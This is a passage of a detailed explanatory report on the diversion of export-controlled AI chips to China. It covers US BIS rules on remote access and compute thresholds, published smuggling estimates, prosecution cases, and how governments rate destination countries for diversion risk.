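# AI chip diversion risk: how governments rate destinations and decide where large training clusters may be built

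## Diversion, AI chips and the export rules that cover them

AI chip diversion is the unauthorised transfer of export-controlled AI chips, or of the computing power they supply, to a country, company or use that the controls bar. Companies use these chips to train and run large AI models. American firms, led by Nvidia, design most of the best ones, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The law on diversion is therefore mostly American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces it as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

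When a company applies for tens of thousands of AI chips for a data centre in, say, Malaysia, an official has to judge where those chips, or their output, will end up. The application describes the buyer and the building as they are at the time. The chips will run for years, during which the buyer can sell them, come under new owners or take on new tenants. Diversion risk is a regulator's estimate of how likely it is that chips sent to a given destination will end up serving unauthorised users in one of these ways.

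### Forms of diversion

The simplest form of diversion is onward shipment. A distributor or data centre in a permitted country takes delivery, then sends the hardware to a restricted country. Under US rules, the restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). Because the hardware physically crosses a border, an investigator can look for evidence such as an empty rack.

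In a concealed purchase, the chips go to the declared destination and stay there, but the named owner is not the real one. US rules treat a company as restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country, wherever the company operates. A buyer registered in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen needs the same permission as the parent would, which gives the parent a reason to hide. An inspector who counts the chips will find them all, so BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires chip exporters and data centres to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in restricted countries.

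In an arrangement usually called remote access, a company in a restricted country rents time over a network on chips that a permitted company owns and houses. The chips are not shipped to the restricted country, and the arrangement need not involve deception. For example, a developer in Beijing can train a model on chips in Johor.

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how a Chinese company can also get advanced computing power by designing its own chips and having a foundry outside China make them. The November 2026 rule also tightens controls on this route, which differs from diversion because no finished American chip changes hands.

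### Why renting long seemed lawful

Export law developed around transfers of goods and know-how, and BIS used to apply the same logic to cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's earlier advice that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". On that reasoning, the service fell outside the EAR.

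In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips exported to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a restricted country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary that bought chips in Malaysia therefore needed a licence, but BIS did not expressly address the case of a Malaysian operator that bought the chips and rented them to the Chinese firm. National Law Review reports that Chinese companies then appeared free to rent the chips they could not buy, that data centres went up in neighbouring countries to serve them, and that observers regularly listed Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top ten importers of AI chips. According to the same article, few people would bother to smuggle chips into China while selling the chips' output to China appeared legal. If that is right, a ban on renting will push some of the demand back towards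 smuggling.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre gives restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million units of computing power (the measure is explained below). According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also now holds that the phrase "for an entity" always covered a restricted-country company that had remote use of more than half of a data centre's total computing power. BIS advises companies in breach under that reading to disclose the breach voluntarily.

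Lawyers doubt parts of this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". WilmerHale also questions the statutory basis, because BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to remote access. BIS would have had less need for the bill if it already had that authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

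BIS was, however, already using licences to govern remote access before November 2026. A January 2026 rule required anyone applying to sell certain chips to China to list the remote users based in, or with a parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran (Federal Register, 2026). Still, setting conditions for a licence applicant is a lesser power than prohibiting conduct by an operator who never applied. For a new site, renting above the threshold to restricted-country companies now requires a licence. The status of rentals before November 2026 remains unsettled.

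### How a licence works, and how far US law reaches

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction. The seller first classifies the product under the EAR, which list controlled goods by number (3A090 for advanced AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them). It then checks the destination, recipient and use, any of which can make a licence necessary. Destination rules apply whatever the buyer plans to do, while end-use rules depend on what the seller knows. The EAR define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the end-use rules by ignoring warning signs. If a licence is necessary and no exception applies, the seller applies to BIS with supporting evidence, and BIS decides together with other agencies.

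Under the January 2026 rule, companies exporting chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that their total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what they ship for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

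Permission for the first sale does not by itself authorise later re-exports or in-country transfers. Under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport*, a re-export includes an actual shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as the operator in Malaysia shipping its chips to Thailand. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, which would include the operator selling its chips to a neighbour in Kuala Lumpur.

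BIS stated in the November 2026 rule that changing the end use of chips from a permitted one to a prohibited one counts as an in-country transfer. An operator that has served local banks for two years and then signs up a Chinese AI developer may therefore need a licence, even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale adds that the duty falls on whoever possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it.

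American export rules can apply to a chip made in Taiwan, built into a server in Malaysia and sold by a distributor in Singapore to a data centre in Thailand. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, US jurisdiction covers goods of US origin, anything exported from the United States, foreign goods with enough American content (generally 25% under the *de minimis* rule, or 10% for sanctioned destinations), and certain foreign goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or equipment.

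US control of AI chips rests mostly on this last ground, the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the rule can cover an item that is made entirely abroad, contains no American parts and never enters the United States, because its maker used American design software or machines designed in America. BIS kept the worldwide version for advanced computing in November 2026. A foreign-made chip under US control stays under it when built into a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, 2026), so the controls can also cover the server in Thailand.

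### Licence review policies

BIS publishes in advance how it will review each class of licence application. Under a presumption of approval, it expects to grant the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. In case-by-case review, officials weigh the facts of the transaction without a presumption either way.

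The license review stance affects how many applications are filed, because companies rarely put effort into applications they expect to be denied. When BIS moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it forecast about 100 more applications a year for that reason.

A policy also depends on the combination of item, place and buyer. Under the January rule, an H200 shipped from the United States to a company in China gets case-by-case review, but the same chip for that company's data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial.

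### Measuring a chip, and what makes a cluster

To write thresholds, regulators need a number for computing power. The American one is total processing performance, or TPP. Its building block is the multiply-accumulate: the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations. AI models consist very largely of this step. The formula is

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

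Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length keeps a manufacturer from changing the score just by quoting speed at a different bit length.

For Nvidia's H100, National Law Review estimates a TPP of 15,832. At 8 bits that corresponds to 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, or 1,979 trillion operations:

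2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits, a chip would reach the same score with half the speed. The article's estimates for other chips are 20,919 for AMD's MI325X, 36,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 54,000 for its B300. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review only to chips that score below 21,000. By those estimates, the MI325X is 81 points under the limit and the B200 is about 15,000 over it.

TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which often limits how quickly a model runs. The H200, for example, has the same TPP as the H100 despite its faster memory. BIS therefore set a separate memory bandwidth ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second in January 2026.

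The score also does not account for the fast links between chips that a training cluster needs. One chip would take too long to train a large model, so engineers split the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging partial results. A warehouse of 20,000 H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 317 million, but without fast links the chips cannot train a large model together. BIS used to regulate the link speed of individual chips, but in October 2023 it replaced that test with one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reported.

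Connections became relevant to the rules again in November 2026, this time between data centers. BIS counts computing power across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight describes as separate sites connected physically or digitally so that they can operate as a single pool. An operator therefore cannot get under the threshold by splitting a tenant's capacity between two linked buildings. An official judging a site has to assess how much networked capacity one customer can command, and the number of chips on a single invoice may be a poor guide to that.

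### The case for control and the main objection

BIS gives national security as the reason for its export controls. When it later revised its October 2023 rules, BIS described them as a way to limit China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". The November 2026 rule lists more feared uses: more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. (Under an executive order, the rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence".) In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. A cluster that can train a commercial chatbot can also train a model for an intelligence service, and a regulator abroad cannot easily see which it is doing.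 BIS therefore controls capacity and makes few exceptions based on what the chips are used for. One is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank what they show, because BIS does not regard them as the same threat.

Chipmakers object that lost sales weaken the industry the controls are meant to keep ahead. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body of US chip companies, argues that foreign revenue pays for research and new factories. It put the overseas share of US semiconductor sales at 75% in April (SIA 2024) and at more than 80% in July (SIA 2024). Both figures cover all chips and all foreign buyers, so they indicate the industry's general exposure but don't measure what AI chip controls cost it. Chipmakers also object that buyers who face refusals and long delays for American chips may turn to Chinese ones and stay with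 them. BIS gave this some weight in its October 2023 changes, which included a presumption of approval for certain products that face foreign competition. The objection is strongest where the buyer is honest and a Chinese substitute is good enough, and much weaker against checks that stop only diverted shipments.

### Chronology of the rules

Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) records that BIS widened its first controls after a year in which it saw Chinese entities use third countries to obtain restricted items. The main steps are these:

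- 7 October 2022: BIS imposes controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, aimed mainly at China and Macau.
- 17 October 2023: BIS brings in less powerful chips and extends licensing to some 43 countries, and to restricted-country companies elsewhere.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts all countries into three tiers for AI chips.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule; it later clarifies that certain older chip controls remain in force.
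- 15 January 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: BIS's remote-access rule takes effect, adds licence requirements for five countries on grounds of diversion risk, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

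## How many chips are diverted, and by what routes

Researchers outside government have produced the main public estimates of AI chip smuggling to China. They cannot count smuggled chips directly, so they extrapolate from known cases. Their central estimates for 2024 and 2025 are in the hundreds of thousands of chips, with very wide margins of error.

### Published estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed in 2023 that smugglers would get hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. It also gave reasons to expect larger operations later.

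CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) as a front, order large volumes from server builders or chipmakers, and re-export part of the delivery. The estimates come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of outcomes.

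The estimate's inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, come largely from press reports. The number of front companies is probably the least reliable, because a successful front looks like an ordinary customer. If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the computing power China acquired for training in 2024, but CNAS gives a range of 1% to 40% for that share.

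Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected the CNAS figure forward to 2025, so any error in that figure carries over into his projection. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. A B200 counts as more than two H100s. The unit matters because smugglers moved to newer models in 2025, so smuggled computing power grew faster than the number of smuggled chips.

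The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It puts the total smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip must be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from diversions and once from sales.

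For its supply-side estimate, Epoch AI started with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then raised it for undetected smuggling, reaching a median of about 530,000. For its China-side estimate, it multiplied the number of black-market vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sold in a year (204 to 12,000). For example, 75 vendors with annual sales of 1,600 chips each, near the geometric middle of both ranges, would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI then added a share for buyers who bypass vendors, reaching a median of about 700,000. The headline number blends the two estimates.

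Estimates of total diversion depend heavily on the share assumed to appear in public cases. Epoch AI assumes this share is about 25%, but possibly as little as 10% or as much as 80%. It bases this assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. If the public cases included 200,000 H100-equivalents that actually reached China, the total would be 250,000 at 80% detection and 2 million at 10%.

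Two cases, Super Micro Computer and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the case list's total. Super Micro is an American server builder whose employees face charges, and Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company still under investigation. Because the Megaspeed case is unresolved, Epoch AI treated the number of chips the company diverted as anything from zero to 50,000.

Epoch AI sets the estimates side by side, with 90% ranges in brackets:

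| Estimate | Year | Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Because these estimates share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS, so a mistake in CNAS's analysis of the Chinese market would affect all of them.

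Epoch AI estimates that the publicly alleged total of smuggled chips equals a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies that legal imports and domestic production supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would then make up roughly a third of China's computing power at the median estimate, a fifth at the low end of the range, and more than half at the high end.

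### The sales chain and the prosecutions

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. It sells most of them to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte, which combine them with other firms' parts. A server builder sells the finished machines to a distributor or reseller, or directly to a data centre operator, which uses them or rents them out. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, Nvidia's chief executive blames this "very complicated" chain for the smuggling. In the known cases, chips were diverted at almost every stage of the chain.

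One case allegedly involved staff at Nvidia, which designs the chips. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in August 2026 over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), the prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure" and also charged employees of Super Micro.

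The largest American case involves employees of the server builder Super Micro. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse a senior vice president and a sales manager of directing executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion of servers, many of which went on to China.

Chips are also allegedly diverted through dealers and small buyers inside the United States. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes the charges against Greg Lui, owner of the supplier Earthmade Computer, who allegedly bought servers with false end-user documents and sent them through Malaysia and Singapore. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports that prosecutors in a Florida case charged four people with using Janford Realtor, a property company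 that was the buyer on paper, to move hundreds of chips.

Chips sold legally can also be diverted after they reach the foreign buyer. Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 restricted chips found in a Shanghai data centre to a customer in Malaysia that had received it as a sample unit in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had the required permits and had signed anti-diversion agreements, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The company has asked the customer, which it has not named, for an explanation.

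In most of these cases the declared buyer was plausible, and the deception was about who that buyer was or what it would do with the chips. Prosecutors describe front companies, false paperwork, altered labels and decoy equipment for inspectors.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants across five American cases, with some guilty pleas, some judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. One of the older cases belongs to a federal operation called Gatekeeper, which The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) dates to 8 December 2025. An indictment contains what prosecutors believe they can prove. A guilty plea is one defendant's admission, which the other defendants may still contest, and a conviction requires a court to accept a plea or reach a guilty verdict.

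Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing the $2.5 billion of servers ordered in the Super Micro case with the about $510 million worth that prosecutors specifically say went to China over a few weeks in spring 2025.

| Case | Charges public | Scale alleged | Transit country | Latest reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
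| Server fraud cases, Singapore | From February 2025 | $390m of transactions in the first case | Singapore | Four people and four companies charged | CNAS; Outlook India |
| ALX Solutions, US | 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Malaysia, Singapore | Charged | Epoch AI; EconoTimes |
| Janford Realtor, US | November 2025 | Hundreds of chips | Not specified | Four people charged | Maruccia |
| Hao Global (Gatekeeper), US | December 2025 | 1,776 H100s | Not specified | Plea deal | Epoch AI; The Wire China |
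| Super Micro employees, US | March 2026 | $2.5bn ordered, at least $510m diverted | Unnamed Southeast Asian country | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large | AP; EconoTimes |
| Keelung case, Taiwan | August 2026 | 130 servers, 74 of them sent to China | Taiwan | Nine people indicted | EconoTimes |
| Earthmade Computer, US | October 2026 | Over $300m | Malaysia, Singapore | Owner arrested and charged | Diario TI; Outlook India |

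Court cases supply the best detail, because investigators can obtain bank records, messages and testimony. But they understate total diversion because they leave out every scheme that nobody caught. The allegations in an individual case can also overstate how much was diverted, until a court tests them. Cases also become public late. Lui's alleged shipments, for example, date from 2023 and 2024. Even a conviction may not show that chips reached China. The Singapore defendants are charged with deceiving suppliers about the end user, which prosecutors could prove without showing that any server arrived there.

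### Evidence from outside the courts

Customs records can reveal shipments that investigators have not traced. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have a motive to misdescribe the goods when they leave Malaysia, but less of one when they arrive in China, because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips under US export control. At about $31,000 per chip, the price in the Super Micro case with the server included, the $3.2 billion gap would represent roughly 100,000 chips, or about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the total smuggled by all routes.

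That conversion is a high-end interpretation of the gap, because ordinary servers share the customs category and two countries often record the same shipment differently, for instance when goods pass through a third port. On the other hand, the comparison misses any goods that smugglers misdeclared in both countries. Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

Malaysian seizures support the idea that exporters misdescribe goods. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 falsely declared servers in June 2026 and 30 more in October. The officers have linked one network to seizures worth over $25 million across at least five cases.

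Searching records for named chips gives much smaller totals. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutes, which had bought them as part of larger contracts. The method rarely flags a legal shipment by mistake, but smugglers can evade it by leaving the model number off the paperwork, and C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume.

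Import records can also make diversion look larger than it is, if a reader assumes that purchased chips were diverted. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* relays a November 2026 claim by The Information, a technology news site, that a network around Megaspeed moved at least 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion to China. Reuters could not verify the claim. Well over half of that value is hardware imported through Megaspeed, and Nvidia had catalogued much of the company's hardware in its data centres. Unless those machines were moved afterwards, not all of the imported hardware can be in China.

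Resale listings are the evidence closest to the Chinese buyer. CNAS found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and their stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Listings can overstate the number of chips because several sellers may advertise the same stock and some may have none, but they also miss chips that companies source for themselves without advertising.

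Interviews also provide deal sizes, but they have similar faults. One broker described an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Gregory Allen, in written testimony to the House science committee, describes smuggling networks with H100 transactions of more than $100 million. Smugglers have reasons to boast to customers and to say little to reporters, and it is hard to know which tendency is stronger.

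Company disclosures can use serial numbers to establish a single machine's path, as Gigabyte's did. But companies seldom trace a machine until someone finds it in the wrong place, and they have an interest in concluding that the fault occurred after their own sale. Their disclosures are therefore of little use for estimating the total number of chips diverted.

Another check compares the chips sold to a country with the power its data centres can supply. An H100 draws a roughly known amount of electricity, so if a country has bought far more chips than its data centres can run, some must be in storage or elsewhere. Epoch AI cites a similar comparison for Megaspeed, based on racks instead of power. The company imported at least 136,000 graphics processors, and Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

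The missing 50,000 chips may have gone to China, or they may have been waiting for installation. A US official who visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in 2024 found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, which fits either explanation. The check is even less precise when applied to a whole country. It will overstate diversion where construction lags behind deliveries and understate it where data centres have spare power.

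### Computing power rented abroad

All these estimates cover chips that crossed into China, not the computing capacity that Chinese companies rented in other countries while doing so still appeared lawful. For example, Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

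The rented total is even less certain than the smuggled one. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide from 2022 to 2025, of which about 9 million are open to commercial rental. The 9 million is an upper limit for China, because customers worldwide share it. Still, Chinese companies would have needed to rent only about 7% of it to match Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute.

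Some individual deals appear to have been large. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Greek account of documents that Reuters obtained, reports that Megaspeed signed contracts worth $13.3 billion in 2024 and 2025, some with a Singapore subsidiary of China's Alibaba. The documents include a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, under an agreement to supply computing power. Each system was priced at about $3.5 million, so they are probably 72-chip racks like the one in Shanghai. If so, the order covers about 32,000 chips, equivalent to some 70,000 H100s, which is more than a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

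The documents record orders, which may not have been delivered. They do not identify the end users or establish that the hardware went to China or that Chinese companies used it remotely. Renting plausibly gave Chinese developers more computing power than smuggling did, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

### Claims that diversion is small or unproven

Nvidia long played down chip smuggling. When prosecutors announced the Janford case, a spokesman told reporters that smuggling was "extremely difficult and risky", because data centres are complex and Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products. In March 2026 the company told AP that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board". On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

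The complexity argument has some force for a smuggler carrying loose chips in a suitcase, but less for one who ships complete servers or racks, as several of the cases allege. The lack of repairs lowers the value of smuggled hardware, but Epoch AI reports that it can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so buyers evidently accept the risk.

In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang also places the smuggling far from Nvidia, attributing it to "our customers' customers' customer". Some cases fit that description, but in the Super Micro case the suspect buyer was the server builder's own customer, one link closer to Nvidia. Nvidia can also learn more about later buyers than the phrase suggests. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, citing the Financial Times, reports that server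 builders that buy at scale must provide information about their end customers, and that Nvidia refuses sales meant for companies on its block list.

The allegations against Megaspeed are unproven. US officials who inspected its Malaysian site suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting. Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof either, but he also said that some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments had been blocked, so the lack of proof is weaker evidence that no chips were diverted.

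A sceptical count of Epoch AI's case list would exclude Megaspeed and include only the $510 million that prosecutors specify in the Super Micro case. That leaves about 60,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 5% of what China imported lawfully or made itself. The true total would be about 75,000 if investigators have caught 80% of all diversion, and 240,000 if they have caught 25%.

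## The tests that make a country low or high risk

An official deciding which export applications to refuse needs to assess the destination country as well as estimate how many chips reach China. Governments make this assessment by rating destinations. Arms exporters have done so for years and have written down their criteria. The American chip rules mostly list countries, with a sentence or two of explanation.

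### Older tests that state their factors

The European Union's Common Position 2008/944 gives member states eight criteria for judging applications to export military equipment. Under the seventh, which covers diversion, officials must consider the buyer country's legitimate defence needs and its technical ability to use the equipment. They must also consider whether the country can enforce its own export controls, whether it has respected earlier conditions on re-export, how likely the equipment is to reach undesirable destinations or terrorists, and the risk that someone will reverse-engineer it.

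Technical ability is on the list because an order for goods that a country cannot use suggests that somebody else wants them. If an army orders missiles but has no launchers for them, an official should ask where the missiles are going. The same reasoning applies to a country that orders more AI chips than its data centres can power.

The Common Position gives the factors no weights, so two governments can apply it to the same sale and disagree. To limit this, a government that refuses a licence must tell the other member states why. If another member state wants to approve an essentially identical sale within three years, it must first consult the government that refused.

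The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, gives less detail on what makes a country risky. Article 11 requires an exporting state to assess the risk of diversion and consider ways to reduce it, such as a programme agreed with the importing state. The exporting state may examine the parties to the sale, ask for more documents or assurances, or refuse the export. States along the route must cooperate and exchange information where their laws allow.

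The closest American precedent is the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010, in which Congress tried to stop sensitive goods from reaching Iran through third countries. The Director of National Intelligence reports which governments he believes are allowing diversion. The president must then designate a country a "Destination of Diversion Concern" if he determines that its government allows "substantial" diversion, and the act lists criteria for deciding what is substantial. Within 45 days of reporting the designation to Congress, he must require licences for the goods concerned, with a presumption of denial. He can delay the licence requirement for up to a year if the government is strengthening its controls and intercepting shipments. The designation ends when he certifies that the controls are adequate.

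| Factor | EU criterion seven | Arms Trade Treaty, Article 11 | US Iran sanctions act of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past diversion | The country's record on re-export conditions | Not listed | Volume of goods diverted through the country |
| Export controls | Whether the country can apply effective ones | Not listed | Whether the country's controls are inadequate |
| Government's conduct | Not listed separately | Cooperation and exchange of information between states | Unwillingness or inability to control diversion, or to help the United States intercept it |
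| Need and ability to use the goods | Defence needs and technical ability | Not listed | Not listed |
| Parties to the sale | Not listed | The exporting state may examine them | Not listed |
| Who else might gain | Terrorists; anyone who reverse-engineers the goods | Not listed | Iranian end users and intermediaries |

None of these laws was written for AI chips, and none sets a numerical threshold. But the government of a designated country can learn from the 2010 act what the president must consider, what would postpone the licence requirement, and what would end it.

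### October 2023: existing country groups as a stand-in

When BIS extended its chip controls to more countries in October 2023 to stop diversion, it used existing country lists instead of writing a diversion test. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Group D contains countries of concern to the United States, with D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for arms embargoes. Group A contains partners, and those in A:5 and A:6 qualify for easier trade in some sensitive goods. The October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6.

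Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists 45 such destinations, made up of China, Macau and the 43 countries that BIS added. BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications for Macau and the embargoed countries. It presumed approval for the other 20 or so, including Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Vietnam, unless the buyer was a company from a restricted country.

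Even when BIS expects to grant a licence, officials learn from the application who is buying and how much, and they can still attach conditions or refuse the occasional bad application.

The groups matched diversion risk only loosely. A country is in D:4 because of concern about missiles, which is weak evidence of whether its distributors resell servers. Membership of a partner group could also override a warning. Cyprus was under a US arms embargo in 2023 but is not among the 45, because it was also in A:6.

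The larger problem was that the groups, which were based on older worries, missed the countries where the chip trade would go. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were on none of the three D lists, so an ordinary buyer in Johor needed no licence. Data centres were then built in these countries to serve Chinese customers, and Malaysia and Singapore appear most often as transit countries in the smuggling cases. The 2023 list may have pushed business to Malaysia and Singapore, or it may have made little difference, since both already had large electronics and shipping industries.

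### January 2025: eighteen low-risk destinations

The October 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips only for countries that BIS had listed, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule required one for all countries except those BIS had exempted. If BIS overlooked a risky country under the first rule, smugglers would gain a route. If it overlooked a safe country under the second, that country would face delays and paperwork.

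Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement that sorted countries into tiers. "Tier 1" contained 18 countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Most other countries faced caps on chip imports, and restricted countries remained largely barred from importing the chips.

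In the preamble, BIS gave two reasons for the choice, both in general terms. The governments of these places had taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and their companies could be expected to use advanced AI in ways that served interests they shared with the United States. The second reason concerns alignment with the United States rather than diversion, and officials also described the list that way in public. According to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), a senior official said that "certain allied countries and partners" would be exempt.

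Neither reason explains the omissions very well. BIS left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece. All EU members apply the same regulation on exports of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), so the law is no basis for treating Germany and Poland differently. Each country enforces the regulation itself, and enforcement could differ, but BIS published no comparison. The distinction is also hard to defend as a barrier to diversion, because the single market allows most dual-use goods to move from Germany to Poland without a licence.

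Alliance with the United States does not explain which countries made the list either. Nineteen other NATO members were left off, while neutral Ireland was included. BIS may have favoured countries with a large AI industry or a place in the chip supply chain. That would fit Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, but it fits New Zealand less well.

FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that officials meant to keep large clusters open to "responsible foreign entities and destinations" that accepted safety and security measures. A country outside the 18 therefore had a way to get American chips, but no published way to join the list. Jason Oxman, head of the trade group Information Technology Industry Council, complained that the rule "threatens to fragment global supply chains" and that the administration had not properly consulted the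 industry.

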